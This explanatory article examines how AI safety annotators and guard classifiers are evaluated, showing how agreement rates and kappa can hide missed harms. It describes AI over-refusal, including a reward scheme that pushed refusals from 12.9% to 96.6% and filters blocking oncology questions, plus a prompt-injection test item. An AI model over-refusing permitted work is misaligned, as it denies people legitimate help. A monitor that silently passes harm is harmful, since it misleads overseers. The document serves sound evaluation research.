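# Missed harms, false alarms and agreement rates: measuring AI annotators of safety labels

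## The two errors an AI annotator can make

An AI annotator is a language model, or a smaller classifier trained for the job, that assigns labels a human rater would otherwise assign. In AI safety work, it usually labels requests or responses as harmful or benign, and a model's responses to requests as refusal or compliance. Researchers call the annotator a judge when it grades another model's responses. To find out how far they can trust it, they have people label a sample of the same items and compare the labels. The human label, usually a majority vote, is the reference label, and raw agreement is the share of items on which the annotator's label matches it.

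Raw agreement combines two kinds of error in one number. An annotator can call a harmful item benign (a missed harm) or call a benign item harmful (a false alarm). The two are rarely equally common or equally serious.

How much either mistake matters depends on how the label is used. Many labels are used to compute a benchmark score. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tests whether rewording or translating a harmful request changes how models respond. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label whether each response is a refusal and whether it contains operationally useful harmful content. The benchmark's results are tallies of those labels. A cheaper method, a program that searches responses for fixed phrases, marked under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

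Other labels go into content filters. Developers run guard models on users' requests and on a model's outputs, and block or reroute whatever the guard flags. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one family of guard models and a third use for labels, in training. The Qwen team had several of its general-purpose models vote on labels for unlabelled text, then trained the guard on the results. It then used the guard's labels as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that score well. A separate project, *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), used Qwen3Guard's labels as rewards for its own model. A mistake by the voting models can therefore pass through the guard into a system that a different group trained.

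Annotators also determine which data a model learns from. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) began with 92,840 preference pairs, each with a "chosen" response that training should favour and a "rejected" one that it should discourage. GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses for safety, and the paper kept only the 10,931 pairs (11.8%) with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

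### One published table

The standard way to separate the two errors is a two-by-two table of the reference label against the annotator's label. By convention, "harmful" is the positive class, so a missed harm is a false negative and a false alarm is a false positive.

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of this kind. The paper tests a defence for audio-language models, which take spoken questions and answer in text. Its main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful questions that a model helps with. The judge was a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on human judgements for an earlier benchmark, SORRY-Bench. To check the judge, annotators labelled 500 responses from five audio models, with and without the defence. They did not know the judge's labels or which model had produced each response.

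| | Judge: harmful | Judge: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: harmful | 183 | 3 (missed harms) | 186 |
| Humans: benign | 43 (false alarms) | 271 | 314 |
| Total | 226 | 274 | 500 |

Every rate in common use is one of these counts, or a sum of them, divided by some total. Most of the confusion comes from the choice of total. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts, except the raw agreement, which comes directly from the paper.

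| Rate | Share of what | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on harmful items (sensitivity, true positive rate) | harmful items that the judge flags | 183/186 = 98.4% |
| Miss rate | harmful items that the judge passes | 3/186 = 1.6% |
| Recall on benign items (specificity, true negative rate) | benign items that the judge passes | 271/314 = 86.3% |
| False-alarm rate | benign items that the judge flags | 43/314 = 13.7% |
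| Precision | flagged items that are harmful | 183/226 = 81.0% |
| Prevalence | all items that are harmful | 186/500 = 37.2% |
| Raw agreement | all items with matching labels | 454/500 = 90.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, here 92.3%. Youden's J is their sum minus one, here 0.85. J is zero for an annotator that flags harmful and benign items at the same rate, which means its flags carry no information about whether an item is harmful.

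Cohen's kappa (κ) starts from raw agreement and takes out what chance alone would produce. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected from two raters who label at random but keep their own label frequencies, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

In this sample humans said benign 62.8% of the time and the judge 54.8%, so by chance they would both say benign on 34.4% of items. The same calculation for harmful (37.2% times 45.2%) gives 16.8%. Adding the two gives a p_e of 0.512, so κ is (0.908 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or 0.811, as the paper reports. A κ of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and a κ of one means it is perfect.

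Lin and colleagues give the false negative rate as "only 3/500", or 0.6%, which is the share of all responses that were missed harms. The rate should be the share of harmful responses that were missed. Since 314 of the 500 responses were benign, 186 were harmful, and the false negative rate is 3/186, or 1.6%. The error matters little here because 1.6% is still low.

Dividing errors by all responses is more misleading in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which checked its judge on 270 responses and reports 86.7% agreement, a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. The paper says that the judge misses one violation in ten and "is rarely too strict". But both error rates are again shares of all 270 responses, representing 26 missed harms and 10 false alarms. With 10 false alarms, the reported precision of 94.4% implies that the judge flagged 177 to 180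 responses. Humans therefore called 193 to 196 responses unsafe and only 74 to 77 safe. On those totals, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both about 13%. The judge is about equally error-prone on each class, and looks lenient in the published figures mainly because more of the responses were harmful.

The same caution applies to ratios of counts. The judge in *SARSteer* raised 43 false alarms and missed 3 harms, a ratio of roughly 14 to 1, but its false-alarm rate was between eight and nine times its miss rate. Both comparisons show a strong lean towards false alarms, which not all AI judges share. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar all made more misses than false alarms under every prompt it tried. Under one prompt, Fanar missed about 14 violations for every false alarm. ChatGPT was the exception and leaned towards false alarms.

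This kind of bias shifts any score calculated from the labels. On the 500 checked responses, the *SARSteer* judge would label 45.2% harmful, compared with 37.2% for humans. Lin and colleagues conclude that their attack success rates are upper bounds. That correctly describes the net effect in this sample, but it is a little strong because the judge also missed three harmful responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* uses similar reasoning to call its rates lower bounds, though its ten false alarms offset a good part of the 26 misses.

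### Two senses in which agreement is symmetric

Raw agreement and κ do not depend on which of the two raters is the reference. If the judge's labels were the reference and the human labels were tested against them, the 43 false alarms would become missed harms and the 3 missed harms would become false alarms. Raw agreement would stay at 90.8% and κ at 0.811, but recall on harmful items would drop from 98.4% to 81.0%, which was the precision before the swap.

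Overall agreement doesn't show how many positives a test misses, a problem that arose earlier in medical statistics. The FDA, the United States regulator of drugs and medical devices, gives an example in its guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests. Two tests each agree with a comparison method on 552 of 572 subjects (96.5%), but one detects 40 of 59 positives (67.8%) and the other 40 of 41 (97.6%). The FDA presents these as two tests compared with the same method on the same people. That is impossible, because the method's total number of positives differs between the two comparisons, but the arithmetic holds because the second set of results is the first with the test and the comparison method swapped.

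Agreement is calculated without regard to the raters' roles, so it can't show which rater is wrong when they differ, or whether either is right when they match. In another of the FDA's examples, a new test and a comparison method agree on 211 of 220 subjects, but both are wrong on 7 of those 211. Human safety labels can be wrong too. The two experts who checked the judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached a κ of only 0.692 with each other. Recall on harmful items is therefore strictly the share of items humans labeled harmful that the AI annotator also labels harmful.

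The second sense concerns the weight of each error. Leave the human labels alone and imagine a different judge that misses 43 of the 186 harmful responses and raises 3 false alarms on the 314 benign ones. It also makes 46 errors, so raw agreement is again 90.8%. Its recall on harmful items is 76.9%. Kappa does move, from 0.811 to 0.794, but only because this judge says "harmful" less often and so has a different chance agreement; nothing in the formula treats a missed harm as worse than a false alarm. Anyone who saw only the two agreement rates would have no reason to prefer the first judge, or to suspect that the second lets through 40 more harmful responses. (How common harm is in the sample affects agreement too, and can make matters worse.)

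Some outputs do not fit the table. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. Strict mode counts this label as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe, so switching from loose to strict can turn a missed harm into a correct flag, or a correct pass into a false alarm. Judges can also decline to answer. In *UDHRBench*, one judge's internal safety filter blocked it from grading some responses, disproportionately those that violated the benchmark's standard. Dropping such items removes harmful cases that the judge never flagged, which makes its recall look better than it was. The FDA advises against discarding equivocal results and suggests calculating the rates twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative.

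### The annotator's errors and the model's behaviour

A false alarm is easy to confuse with over-refusal, a model's refusal of a benign request. Both look like excessive caution, but a false alarm is the annotator's error and over-refusal is the model's. Over-refusal can happen even when the annotator labels everything correctly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes it as a side effect of safety training, with models becoming less helpful on harmless prompts as they become harder to misuse.

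In all 43 false alarms in *SARSteer*, the audio model began with a clear refusal and then added harmless material on the same topic, such as why the request was dangerous or what the legitimate alternatives were. The judge flagged these responses because of their topic, even though the model had behaved well.

The same paper also reports over-refusal, the share of benign questions that a model refuses. Qwen3-Omni refused 1.0% of them with no defence and 55.2% with AdaShield, a defence that adds a warning to the prompt. These are measurements of the model and its defence, and the judge's 13.7% false-alarm rate does not affect them. They do depend on another annotator, because Lin and colleagues counted refusals by searching for listed phrases. The list includes "avoid" and "Hello!", so a friendly and helpful answer could count as a refusal.

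False alarms can still cause refusals of benign requests. If a guard used as a filter flags a harmless question, the user gets no answer or a worse one, whatever the model would have said. In training, false alarms affect the model through the reward. One of the schemes in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a reward of 1 to a response that the guard labels safe and 0 to anything else. If the guard wrongly flags good answers to some kind of medical question, those answers get 0 while a refusal gets 1, and training pushes the model towards refusing.

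In the report's experiment with that scheme, the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% (with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off). The scheme never penalised refusing, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly even if the guard made no errors. The rise therefore shouldn't be blamed on false alarms. When the team added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%.

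### Why the costs differ

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, illustrates the consequences of both errors in a filter. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable 5 without its safeguards has the same hacking abilities as Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had decided in April not to release to the general public. A missed harm could give an attacker access to those abilities, and Anthropic can't take back an answer once it is out, so the company set the filters strictly. In one false alarm, the question "What is protein?" moved the outlet's writer to a weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer.

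One such downgrade matters little, but downgrades are a bigger problem for people whose ordinary work resembles what the filter is designed to detect. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that standard oncology terms set off the safeguards. For a user like him, a filter that keeps misfiring on cancer research can do more damage than the rare harmful request it would otherwise let through. Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger the switch to the weaker model. That figure covers harmful and harmless sessions together, so it doesn't show what share of legitimate biology questions the filter stops or what share of dangerous ones it misses.

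## Why a high agreement rate can hide missed harm

The real judge in *SARSteer* and its imagined mirror image both agreed with humans on 90.8% of responses, because each made 46 errors in 500. This tie depends on the share of harmful responses in the sample. Suppose both judges kept the same error rates on harmful and harmless responses, but only 5% of the responses were harmful instead of 37.2%. The real judge, which misses 1.6% of harmful responses, would agree with humans on 86.9% of items. The imagined judge would agree on 97.9%, eleven points more, even though it misses 23.1% of harmful responses, fourteen times the real judge's rate.

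This happens because raw agreement is an average of the two recalls, weighted by how common each class is. Harmful items make up a share π of the set (the prevalence), and the annotator matches the reference label on a fraction of them equal to its recall on harmful items. Benign items make up the remaining 1 − π, and there the fraction is its recall on benign items. So

agreement = π × recall on harmful items + (1 − π) × recall on benign items.

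The agreement rate is the average of recall on harmful items and recall on benign items, weighted by each group's share of the data. For the real judge, this gives 0.372 × 0.984 + 0.628 × 0.863 = 0.908, the rate that Lin and colleagues report. When 5% of items are harmful, recall on benign items counts 19 times as much toward the agreement rate as recall on harmful items.

These figures, and the others below for imagined annotators, are calculations that assume an annotator's recalls stay the same when prevalence changes. In practice the recalls may change, because the occasional harmful message in ordinary traffic may be harder to spot than the examples researchers collect for a test set.

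An annotator that never flags anything misses every harmful item but labels every benign one correctly, so its agreement rate is 1 − π, where π is the share of items that are harmful. It scores 95% when 5% of items are harmful and 99% when 1% are. When most items are harmful, an annotator that flags everything does better, with an agreement rate of π. About 72% of the checked responses in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* were unsafe, so a judge that flagged all of them would have scored about 72%.

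An annotator that flags some items can easily have a lower agreement rate than one that never flags anything. Compared with never flagging, each correct flag adds one match and each false alarm removes one, so flagging raises agreement only if more than half of the flags are correct (precision above 50%). This is hard to achieve when harm is rare. If 5% of items are harmful and an annotator correctly labels 90% of the harmful items and 90% of the harmless ones, only 32% of its flags are correct. Its agreement rate is 90%, while an annotator that never flags anything reaches 95% despite missing every harmful item.

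### What an agreement rate leaves open

Readers usually have the opposite problem: they know the agreement rate and want to know how much harm the annotator missed. Call the agreement rate A. The annotator got a share 1 − A of all items wrong, and those errors are some mixture of missed harms and false alarms. Missed harms, as a share of all items, equal π times the miss rate. They can't exceed the total number of errors, so

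miss rate ≤ (1 − A) / π,

with a cap at 100%. The annotator reaches this limit if every error is a missed harm. If every error is a false alarm, the miss rate is zero, which is possible whenever A is at least π. Between those two limits, the agreement rate gives no information about the miss rate.

| Prevalence | Agreement if the annotator never flags | Highest miss rate at 95% agreement | Highest miss rate at 99% agreement | Agreement that guarantees a miss rate of 10% or less |
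|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 2% | 95% |
| 20% | 80% | 25% | 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 99% |
| 5% | 95% | 100% | 20% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

At 5% prevalence, an annotator with 95% agreement may have missed all the harm, and one with 99% agreement may have missed a fifth of it. The agreement rate is useful for judging missed harm only when the share of errors is small compared with the prevalence, π. To be sure that the miss rate is no higher than m, a reader needs an agreement rate of at least 1 − πm. That is realistic on a balanced test set. At 1% prevalence, however, ensuring a miss rate of at most 10% requires 99.9% agreement, and human raters are unlikely to agree with each other that often on contested content.

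The same agreement rate can be very informative about benign content, the common class. By the same reasoning, the false-alarm rate can't exceed (1 − A) / (1 − π), which is 5.3% with 95% agreement at 5% prevalence. This is good evidence that the annotator rarely flags benign content, but no evidence that it catches harmful content.

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, where harm was common, the situation was reversed. The judge made 36 errors on 270 responses, of which about 194 were unsafe. Agreement alone would have limited its miss rate to about 19%, while its false-alarm rate could have been as high as almost one half. (Both turned out to be about 13%.)

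A reader who also knows the false-alarm rate doesn't need the limits, because the formula then gives the miss rate exactly.

### A pilot in which a constant label scored higher

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) reports a small study in which an AI judge did worse than a rule that gives every response the same label. The paper is about cases in which a model has to work out which text counts as an instruction. In one item, a webpage contains a command to print the word "BLUE", and the model is supposed to summarise the page without obeying the command. Reynolds wrote 18 items, tested three locally run models on each, and labelled the 54 responses himself. One of the models, GLM-4.7-Flash, then acted as the judge and labelled the same responses.

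On safety risk, the judge matched Reynolds on 39 of the 54 responses, or 72.2%. He had labelled 43 of the responses "no risk", so giving every response that label would have matched him on 79.6%. The judge gave the matching label to none of the 11 responses he had marked as risky. Cohen's kappa was 0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.33.

The 0 of 11 result probably overstates how many risky responses the judge missed, because the safety-risk label has several levels and Reynolds counted only exact matches. If he and the judge chose different levels of risk for a response, it counted as a failure even though both labels indicated some risk.

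The published totals are enough to estimate how often that happened. Since the judge matched none of the 11, all 39 matches came from the 43 risk-free responses, and the judge must have marked the other 4 as risky. A kappa of 0.14 at 72.2% agreement implies a chance agreement of about 0.677, which is possible only if the judge called 45 or 46 responses risk-free in total. It therefore called 6 or 7 of the 11 risky responses risk-free and gave the other 4 or 5 the wrong level of risk.

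If the only labels were "risk" and "no risk", the judge would have caught 4 or 5 of the 11, a recall of 36% or 45%. Its agreement would have been 79.6% or 81.5%, and its kappa 0.30 or 0.39. So it would have tied with the constant label on agreement, or beaten it by one response, while missing more than half of the 11.

The study has other limits. Reynolds wrote the items, decided what a good response would be and did all the labelling, so some of the judge's "errors" may be his. The judge graded 18 of its own responses, and its prompt described the expected behaviour for each item, which should have made the task easier. The items used colour words and dummy secrets in place of dangerous content. Because each item appears three times, the 54 responses carry less information than 54 independent ones would, which is partly why the interval around kappa is so wide. A pilot this small can't show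 how often AI judges fail in this way, but it does show how easily a reader could miss the failure.

Reynolds seems to have changed his interpretation after seeing the baseline. In an earlier version of the paper, he reported the agreement rates without the constant-label scores or kappa, and suggested that the judge could help with triage. In the later version, he adds both and concludes that the judge "missed most of the labels that matter". A simple rule-based check flagged all seven responses that broke the toy policy, and Reynolds now prefers that check for triage.

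He also ran two more judges on the same responses. Their labels for policy compliance make a cleaner example, because almost every response was either compliant or non-compliant. These are the results when the judges could see the expected behaviour:

| Judge | Agreement on policy compliance | Non-compliant responses found |
|---|---|---|
| Constant "compliant" label | 85.2% | 0 of 7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 88.9% | 3 of 7 |
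| Mistral 7B | 72.2% | 5 of 7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 92.6% | 6 of 7 |

Mistral 7B agreed with Reynolds less often than the constant label did, yet it found two more violations than GLM-4.7-Flash, whose agreement was almost 17 points higher. That difference is only two responses, and three of the seven violations come from one item whose expected answer Reynolds is reconsidering, so the table is not a sound basis for ranking these models. Mistral Small had the highest agreement and found the most violations. On a separate label for task success, it also had the highest agreement (77.8%), but it never used the label "partial" and so missed all eleven partial successes.

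### Kappa as a remedy

Cohen's kappa partly fixes this problem by discounting the agreement expected by chance. For an annotator that never flags, observed and chance agreement are both 1 − π, so κ is zero however rare harm is. A reader who sees 95% agreement beside a κ of zero knows that something is wrong.

Trouble starts with annotators that do carry some information. If q is the share of all items that the annotator flags, and J is Youden's J (the two recalls added together, minus one), κ can be written as

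κ = 2π(1 − π)J / (π + q − 2πq).

Prevalence appears in both halves of that fraction. An annotator whose recalls never change will therefore have a different κ on every test set with a different share of harm. Here is one with both recalls at 0.9:

| Prevalence | Miss rate | Agreement | Precision | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 10% | 90% | 32% | 0.43 |
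| 1% | 10% | 90% | 8% | 0.14 |

On the verbal scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which many papers still use, this annotator's agreement with humans is "substantial" in the top row and "slight" in the bottom one. Some of the drop is justified, because at 1% prevalence more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms, which matters to anyone who has to review them. But the miss rate is the same in every row, so a low κ on a set with little harm isn't evidence that the annotator misses much of that harm.

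A high κ on a balanced set also doesn't show that an annotator misses little harm. At 50% prevalence, the denominator in the formula for κ is always one half and κ reduces to 2A − 1, so it adds no information to the agreement rate A. For example, one annotator might have a recall of 0.7 on harmful items and 0.9 on benign ones, while another has those two figures swapped. Both have 80% agreement and a κ of 0.6, but the first misses 30% of the harmful items and the second misses 10%.

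Balancing the test set is still worthwhile because it tightens the limit on the miss rate, but it doesn't make κ any better for distinguishing these two annotators.

### The dispute over kappa

Statisticians have argued about this behaviour for decades, mostly in medicine and psychology. *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* traces the argument to Feinstein and Cicchetti, who in 1990 described two "paradoxes". First, two raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low κ if most items fall into one class. Second, at the same level of agreement, κ can be higher for raters whose label frequencies differ than for raters whose frequencies match.

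Cohen's κ can be higher for an annotator that flags more often than humans do, which makes some sense for safety labels. Suppose humans call 20 of 100 items harmful. One annotator flags 20 items and gets 10 right, while another flags 40 and catches all 20 harmful ones. Both agree with the humans on 80 items, but κ is 0.38 for the first and 0.55 for the second. When harm is the rarer class and two annotators have equal agreement on the same items, κ is always higher for the one that misses less harm. This is an advantage over raw agreement, though exact ties are rare.

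Most of the literature focuses on high agreement with a low κ, and treats it as a defect to fix. Byrt and colleagues proposed an adjusted kappa in 1993 that equals 2A − 1 for two classes, because it sets chance agreement at one half whatever the raters do. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives the same formula under an older name, the G-index, and proposes a new coefficient, AC1.

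AC1 has the same form as κ but a different chance term. Gwet argues that two raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and he assumes that they then agree about half the time. He estimates how often guessing happens from how evenly the labels are spread across the classes, taking a more even spread as a sign of more guessing. Chance agreement is then 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the two raters call harmful. This is close to zero when harm is rare, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement.

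In an example from Gwet, two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. Both say that 118 have it. One rater says that 5 of the other 7 lack the trait, and the second rater says that the remaining 2 lack it. Agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of κ, is −0.03, and κ is about −0.02. Gwet finds this counterintuitive because he expects two such raters to count as highly reliable. AC1 is 0.94 by his formula. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reports the same pattern, a negative κ and an AC1 close to the raw agreement, in a similar table where the raters agree on cases from only one class.

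If the rare class is harmful content, the 5 cases are the human labels and the 2 are the annotator's flags, then the annotator has missed every harmful item and raised two false alarms. An annotator that never flagged anything would have agreed with the human labels 96% of the time. The 0.94 agreement rate is therefore badly misleading, and it is sensible for κ to be negative.

The disagreement comes from Gwet's model, which assumes that a rater who isn't guessing is always right and that guesses are equally likely to land in either class. Under these assumptions, each rater has the same recall on both classes. That may be fair for two trained clinicians. An annotator that calls everything benign violates the first assumption, since it never guesses and is wrong about every harmful item. Gwet notes that raw agreement also depends on prevalence when the two recalls differ, and that the effect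 is small if they are close. But a safety team checking an annotator usually needs to find out whether the recalls differ, so it can't assume they are equal.

Setting the coefficients side by side makes the problem easier to see. These are imagined annotators on a set with 5% prevalence:

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Agreement | κ | Adjusted kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (never flags) | 0% | 95.0% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
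| 50% | 1% | 96.6% | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 10% | 89.0% | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 10% | 90.0% | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 30% | 71.0% | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Every column puts the annotator that misses half of the harm in first place. Adjusted kappa and AC1 put the one that never flags in second. κ at least places that one last, but it still prefers a miss rate of 50% to one of 10% if the false-alarm rate is low enough. Someone might share that preference, depending on what each error costs, but none of the four coefficients takes that cost as an input. (Youden's J and balanced accuracy don't change with prevalence, but they add the two recalls together and so can't separate the errors either.)

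Several papers nonetheless recommend AC1 for skewed data. Xie (2013) argues that AC1 is better for yes-or-no labels. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* suggests switching to AC1 once one class makes up more than 60% of the items. That threshold seems much too low, because for an annotator with a recall of 0.9 on both classes, κ falls only from 0.80 to 0.79 as one class grows from 50% to 60% of the items.

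It is also tempting to report whichever coefficient makes agreement look better. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, co-written by Gwet, one pair of clinicians diagnosing one personality disorder had a κ of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. Using AC1 instead of κ moved the pair from "moderate" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against this, because the scale was written for κ and the two coefficients aren't comparable.

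Vach and Gerke (2023) make the more basic objection in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. When two raters' labels are unrelated, κ is zero, but AC1 can be positive or negative. If agreement stays fixed while the labels become more lopsided, κ falls and AC1 rises. Replacing one coefficient with the other therefore changes what the researcher is measuring.

### What kappa is for

The best defence of κ is that it suits the question of whether two raters are interchangeable on a particular set of items, and was never meant to measure missed harm. A team that wants to move half of a stream of messages from human labellers to an AI annotator needs to know whether the two halves would get comparable labels. The answer should depend on prevalence. If 1% of messages are harmful, an annotator with a 10% false-alarm rate will raise many flags that people wouldn't have raised, and a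 κ of 0.14 is a reasonable warning.

κ measures how interchangeable two raters are, so it stays the same when they swap places. This makes it a good fit for raters of equal standing, such as the two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*. But when we check an annotator against a reference label, the two have different roles, and passing a harmful item is a different error from flagging a benign one.

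κ can still help someone who wants the two error rates and has only summary figures, provided that the paper also gives agreement and prevalence. Rearranging the formulas gives the share of items that the annotator flagged,

q = [(1 − A)/(1 − κ) − π] / (1 − 2π),

and missed harms are then (1 − A + π − q)/2 of all items. False alarms are the rest of the errors. With the rounded κ of 0.811 from *SARSteer*, this gives between 3 and 5 missed harms in 500 responses, and the true number was 3. The method is sensitive to rounding, especially when prevalence is near one half. At exactly 50% it fails altogether, because κ is then only a rescaled agreement rate and every split of the errors gives the same value.

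## What recall on each class shows about current annotators

Neither agreement nor κ reliably shows how much harm an annotator misses, so it makes sense to measure missed harms and false alarms directly. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measures both for six general-purpose models and four guard models, with three more models for reference. It uses 198 to 200 items from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, and about half the items from each are harmful according to that benchmark's own labels. The benchmarks cover requests, responses, jailbreak attempts, offensive dialogue, statements about social groups and everyday moral judgements. The general-purpose models all receive the same instruction and answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to pass it.

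| Model | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 8.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (reference) | 85.6% | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (reference) | 84.7% | 24.9% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 26.1% | 15.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 54.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 7.7% | 84.8% |

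The first four models are within four points of each other in accuracy, but their miss rates range from 7.5% to 24.9%. GPT-4.1-mini is more accurate than Gemma-2-9B but misses more than three times as many harmful items. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen2.5-32B differ by less than a point in accuracy, yet one misses about a fifth of the harmful items and the other about a twelfth.

The two weakest models in the table fail in opposite ways. OLMo-2-7B fails to flag more than half of the harmful items, including a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. Llama-3.1-8B flags 92% of harmful items but also 85% of benign ones, including someone's account of how freeing it was to come out to their parents. Its Youden's J is about 0.08, barely better than flagging at random.

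A balanced test set shows both missed harms and false alarms. On a test with only harmful items, Llama-3.1-8B would rank second of the eight models. On a test with 5% harmful items, the same error rates would give OLMo-2-7B 88% agreement and Qwen2.5-32B 82%, although OLMo misses six times as many harmful items as Qwen. The balanced set has about 700 items of each kind, enough to estimate recall on both.

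Balancing has a price, which is that the set no longer resembles anything an annotator would see in use. The benign half includes many items that researchers wrote to look dangerous, such as those in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. False-alarm rates on ordinary messages could be much lower. Hu also left out the ToxiGen statements that human raters had put in the middle of the toxicity scale, and annotators would presumably have struggled most with those. Precision would also be different in ordinary use, where harm is rarer. (Hu has a separate calculation of which model would be cheapest at various levels of prevalence and cost.)

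### Guard models on the same items

Hu's four guard models, which are built solely to label harmful content, raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but two of them missed much more harm. These averages exclude the benchmark of moral judgements, which the guards were not designed for.

| Annotator | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |
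| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Average of six general-purpose models | 18.2% | 32.9% |

The comparison with the average slightly favors the guards, because Llama-3.1-8B raises the average. Without it, the general-purpose models' average false-alarm rate is about 23%. OLMo-2-7B's rate is 11%, lower than those of two guards. WildGuard and Aegis also had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names.

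ShieldGemma missed 50% of the harmful test items, but its policy covers four types of harm, while BeaverTails alone has fourteen. When a guard passes content that its policy doesn't mention, it works as its developers intended, even if the benchmark defines that content as harmful. ShieldGemma may therefore be fine for a team that only cares about those four types, but a team that used it as a general safety filter would let half of the harmful test items through.

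A common safeguard is to have people review the items on which the annotator is least confident. Hu calculated that if people reviewed half of the items this way, the error rate on the other half would be 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, down from 13.6% on the full set, and 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B, down from 32.2%. This kind of review is therefore least useful for OLMo, where it is most needed because most of the errors are missed harms.

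### A judge that over-flags, and others that miss

*Safety-Flag* measures annotators on benchmark items. Audits of judges inside particular studies are rarer, and they don't all find the same lean.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an AI office assistant becomes less safe as it builds up a memory of earlier work, for example by passing one patient's details to another patient. The assistant answered each test email once with its memory and once without. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each answer was safe, and one human annotator checked 855 pairs of answers. The rates here are calculated from the published counts.

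| Answers | Agreement | Missed harms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 95.4% | 4 of 83 (4.8%) | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 69% |
| With memory | 86.7% | 2 of 177 (1.1%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) | 61% |

The judge's false-alarm rate is clearly higher than its missed-harm rate only when the assistant has its memory. Without memory, the two rates are almost the same, and false alarms outnumber missed harms only because about nine in ten of the answers were safe. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe the judge's errors as overwhelmingly false positives, which is true of the counts in both rows.

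The paper's main measure combines the two labels. A violation counts as "memory-induced" if the judge calls the answer with memory unsafe and the answer without memory safe, and if the unsafe content can be traced to the memory. On this combined label, the judge found all 81 cases that the human found but added 80 false ones, so its rate was about twice the human's. Combining labels can also turn a missed harm into a false alarm. This happens when the judge misses a violation in the answer without memory but catches the same violation in the answer with memory. In one such case, both answers wrongly confirmed that a student had received a waiver, and the judge flagged only the one with memory.

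Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that their violation rates are upper bounds, which seems right for the audited sample. Their claim that the judge's errors can't explain why violations increase with memory size is less convincing. They argue that the errors don't depend on memory size, but the false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 16.5% when the assistant gained a memory, and some of the errors involve the memory directly. In one, the judge flagged an answer for leaking information about a patient who appeared in the retrieved notes but not in the answer. In another, it flagged an answer for giving a student his own records. An assistant with more memory may give the judge more opportunities for both mistakes. Ruling this out would require false-alarm rates at each memory size.

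In *UDHRBench*, by contrast, most judges lean towards misses rather than false alarms. The judges decide whether a response is compatible with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. These rates are also calculated from published counts. The short prompt gives little more than the task, while the longer one lists the relevant principles and adds four worked examples.

| Judge | Short prompt: misses | Short prompt: false alarms | With examples: misses | With examples: false alarms |
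|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% | 11.9% | 11.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 9.9% | 18.8% | 6.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24.8% | 5.9% | 23.5% | 6.0% |
| Fanar | 68.5% | 1.1% | 54.8% | 2.7% |

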